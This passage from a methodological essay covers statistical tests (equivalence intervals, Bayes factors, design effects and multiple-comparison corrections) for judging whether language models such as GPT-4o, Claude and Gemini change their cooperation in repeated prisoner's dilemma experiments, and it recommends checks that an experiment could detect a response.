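Gemini's fall is so large that neither moderate dependence between calls nor the smaller figure in the supplement's second table would change the verdict.

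GPT-4o's result has a p-value of about 0.38, but its 90% interval runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the tightest equivalence margin the data support is 23 points. Fifty calls could not have supported a much tighter margin, because even identical counts at these rates would have given a 90% interval of about ±15 points.

The conclusion about GPT-4o also depends on which table in the supplement is right. In the second table, cooperation falls by 26 points instead of 8. If those figures come from 50 calls each, the interval for the change runs from −43 to −9 points, and the result would count as a response instead of undetermined.

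The standard formula for the interval fails for Claude because its answers did not vary, which makes the calculated width zero. The ±7 points in the table therefore come from the intervals for the two separate rates. The corresponding 90% interval is about ±5 points. This fits within a margin of 10 points and within the 20-point margin based on half the response of experienced people, but it is slightly too wide for the 4-point margin based on beginners.

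All this applies only to one prompt, and only if the 50 calls are independent, which at temperature 0 they probably are not.

For a model that answers so consistently, it would be more useful to ask what share of wordings would produce a different choice at the new w. Suppose that share is f. The chance that K randomly chosen wordings all produce the same choice at both values is (1 − f)ᴷ. If none of the K wordings shows a change, the data rule out, at the 5% level, any f above

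1 − 0.05^(1/K).

With one wording, the limit is 95%, so finding no change with it rules out almost nothing. The limit falls to 26% with ten wordings and to just under 10% with 30. A researcher could therefore learn much more by using 30 wordings once at each of the two stopping probabilities, which takes 60 calls, than by repeating one wording 50 times at each, which takes 100. If none of the 30 showed a change, the average cooperation rate over such wordings would be unlikely to change by more than 10 points.

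### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 3 means the data are three times as probable without an effect as with one. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore be evidence that there is no effect.

A researcher can't derive a prediction from "there is an effect" without first assuming how large the effect might be. This assumption is called the prior. With flat priors, the hypothesis of no effect is that both conditions share one cooperation rate, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The alternative is that each condition has its own rate, also equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

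For GPT-4o's 17 and 13 cooperative answers, the flat-prior Bayes factor is about 3.1 in favour of no effect. This seems to contradict the undetermined verdict, but the flat prior explains the difference. Two rates drawn independently from 0 to 1 differ by 33 points on average, so this alternative mostly predicts large effects. The data fit no effect better than they fit that mixture, but they say little about an effect of 10 points. The table shows what happens with alternatives that expect smaller changes, using a normal approximation for the last two rows:

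| What the alternative assumes about the change | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| Each rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 3.1 |
| A rise or a fall, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points | 1.2 |
| Only a fall, usually of less than 10 points | 0.8 |

In the last row, the same counts favour a response by only about 1.2 to 1. That row also best fits the theory, which predicts a fall. A researcher who reports only the flat-prior result has chosen the version most favourable to absence, perhaps unintentionally. Corliss and colleagues say they left prior information out of their statistic because of this sensitivity. They also argue that an effect of exactly zero has never been shown to exist, so the question is whether the effect is small enough to ignore. A Bayes factor that tests an effect of exactly zero doesn't answer that question.

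A Bayesian analysis can directly give the probability, given the data, that the change is smaller than the margin. With flat priors on the two rates, the probability that GPT-4o's cooperation changed by less than 10 points is a little under 60%. The result is therefore undetermined, which is consistent with the interval.

Nor do Bayes factors remove the problem of dependent calls. If a model cooperates in all n calls under both conditions, the flat-prior Bayes factor is

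(n + 1)²/(2n + 1).

For Claude's two sets of 50 answers, this gives a factor of about 26 in favour of no effect. If each set is really one answer repeated 50 times, n is 1 and the factor is only 4/3. The same published counts can therefore be strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how many independent observations they contain.

### From an even chance of another round to three in four

A similar recalculation is possible for the apparent null result in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. The pooled cooperation rate of its six models was 38.4% at δ = 0.5 and 37.8% at δ = 0.75. Dal Bó's students raised their cooperation rate by 10 points for the same change in δ, pooled over both payoff tables.

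The paper's tables give percentages, but the expected number of decisions can be calculated from the design. At each δ, there were two sessions of 24 agents, and each agent played four games, which makes 192 appearances. Games have an expected length of two rounds at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75, so there were about 384 and 768 decisions. The following intervals are recalculated from these expected numbers, and the actual numbers may differ because a random draw ended each game.

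If all decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points and the 95% interval about −6.5 to +5.4. That interval excludes the 10-point rise seen in humans, and the 90% interval lies inside a 10-point margin, so on this calculation the response is absent.

But decisions in one game depend on each other, and the same agents play several games. A design effect of 4, chosen only for illustration, would double the standard error. The 95% interval would then run from −12.4 to +11.4 and no longer exclude the human rise. The 90% interval, from about −10.5 to +9.5, would still narrowly exclude the human rise but extend slightly beyond the margin of 10. The claim of absence holds at this margin only if the design effect is below about 3.6, and nobody has published the design effect.

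The result also depends on how the rates are averaged. The published pooled rates, which fall from 38.4% to 37.8%, are not simple averages of the six models' rates. If each model is given equal weight, the rate falls from 41.2% to 36.6%, or about 4.5 points. The interval around that estimate is roughly ±12 points, so the data exclude a 10-point rise but allow a 16-point fall.

It is safer to draw the weaker conclusion that the six models together probably responded less than people did under the same payoffs, at least in their cooperation over all rounds. People raised their cooperation by 19 points. The interval for the models excludes a rise that large, even with a design effect of 4, but this does not show that the models failed to respond.

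The pooled result also does not show that the response is absent in any single model. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 48.4% of about 64 decisions to 36.6% of about 128. Even if all the decisions are independent, the interval for that change runs from −27 to +3 percentage points, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o responded.

### Many comparisons

Pal and colleagues tested five models in five situations, which gives 25 comparisons between w = 0.01 and w = 0.5. In 17 of them, the two counts are identical, at either 0 or 50. Four show large falls, two for Gemini (on the first move and after mutual defection) and two for GPT-5 (after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection). In one borderline case, Gemini's count after mutual cooperation drops from 50 to 44, with a p-value of about 0.03. Dividing the 5% level by 25 to correct for multiple comparisons gives a threshold of 0.002. The four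 large falls are still significant at that threshold, but the borderline one is not.

Gemini may have responded even though its drop failed the corrected test. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −24 to −2, so the data are compatible with a substantial fall. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives, but it also makes null results more common and adds no evidence that the effects are zero. Zhang and Yang call a similar result suggestive. They found that one new version of a model scored proposals more strictly, with a p-value of about 0.045, but the difference was not significant after correction for 11 tests.

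Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Suppose 20 models all respond by exactly the margin, and each has enough data for the test to reach its full 5% error rate. On average, one will pass by chance. A researcher who then reports that this model ignores the future is making a false claim of absence, so researchers who single out the models that pass need to correct for the number tested.

A claim that all the models are unresponsive needs no correction for multiple tests if each model passes at the 5% level, because the claim would be accepted wrongly only if a responsive model passed by accident. But it is harder to establish than a claim about one model. If five unresponsive models each have an 80% chance of passing, and their results are independent, all five pass only 33% of the time. With a margin of 10 percentage points and rates near 50%, raising that to 80% takes about 670 independent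 observations per model and condition, instead of the 430 that give each model an 80% chance.

Choosing a comparison after seeing the results can also bias the conclusion. The change in GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection is undetermined between w = 0.01 and w = 0.5. The same published table also reports 30 cooperative answers at w = 0.2, which is a rise of 26 percentage points from w = 0.01, with an uncorrected interval from about +7 to +45. A researcher could therefore report either a null result or an effect by choosing which pair to compare.

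### Checking that the experiment could detect a response

An experiment can produce a very narrow interval around zero even if it could not have detected a response, for instance because the prompt left out the incentive. Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies a different question, shows how to guard against this. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers did not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. They scored about 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

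Ferrara then trained a model to report such changes and ran it through the same procedure. The model classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, so the procedure could detect the ability. A simple classifier reading the internal activations of two of the models that lacked this training also detected the alterations, with accuracies of 75% and 96%, so those models contained the information even though their answers did not reveal it.

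An experiment on incentives could include a similar check. The researcher would add an instruction to cooperate only if the chance of another round is above 60%, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model then changed its choice at 60%, this would show that it received the probability and could use it, and that the program recorded its choices correctly. It would then be much harder to blame the set-up for a lack of response without the instruction. If the model failed even with the instruction, the original null result would be weak evidence about how it weighs incentives.

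Ferrara also found that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial but reported less confidence when its computation had been altered. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. Token probabilities in a game can likewise shift while the choices stay the same, so a researcher with access to the probabilities should apply the equivalence test to them as well as to the choices.
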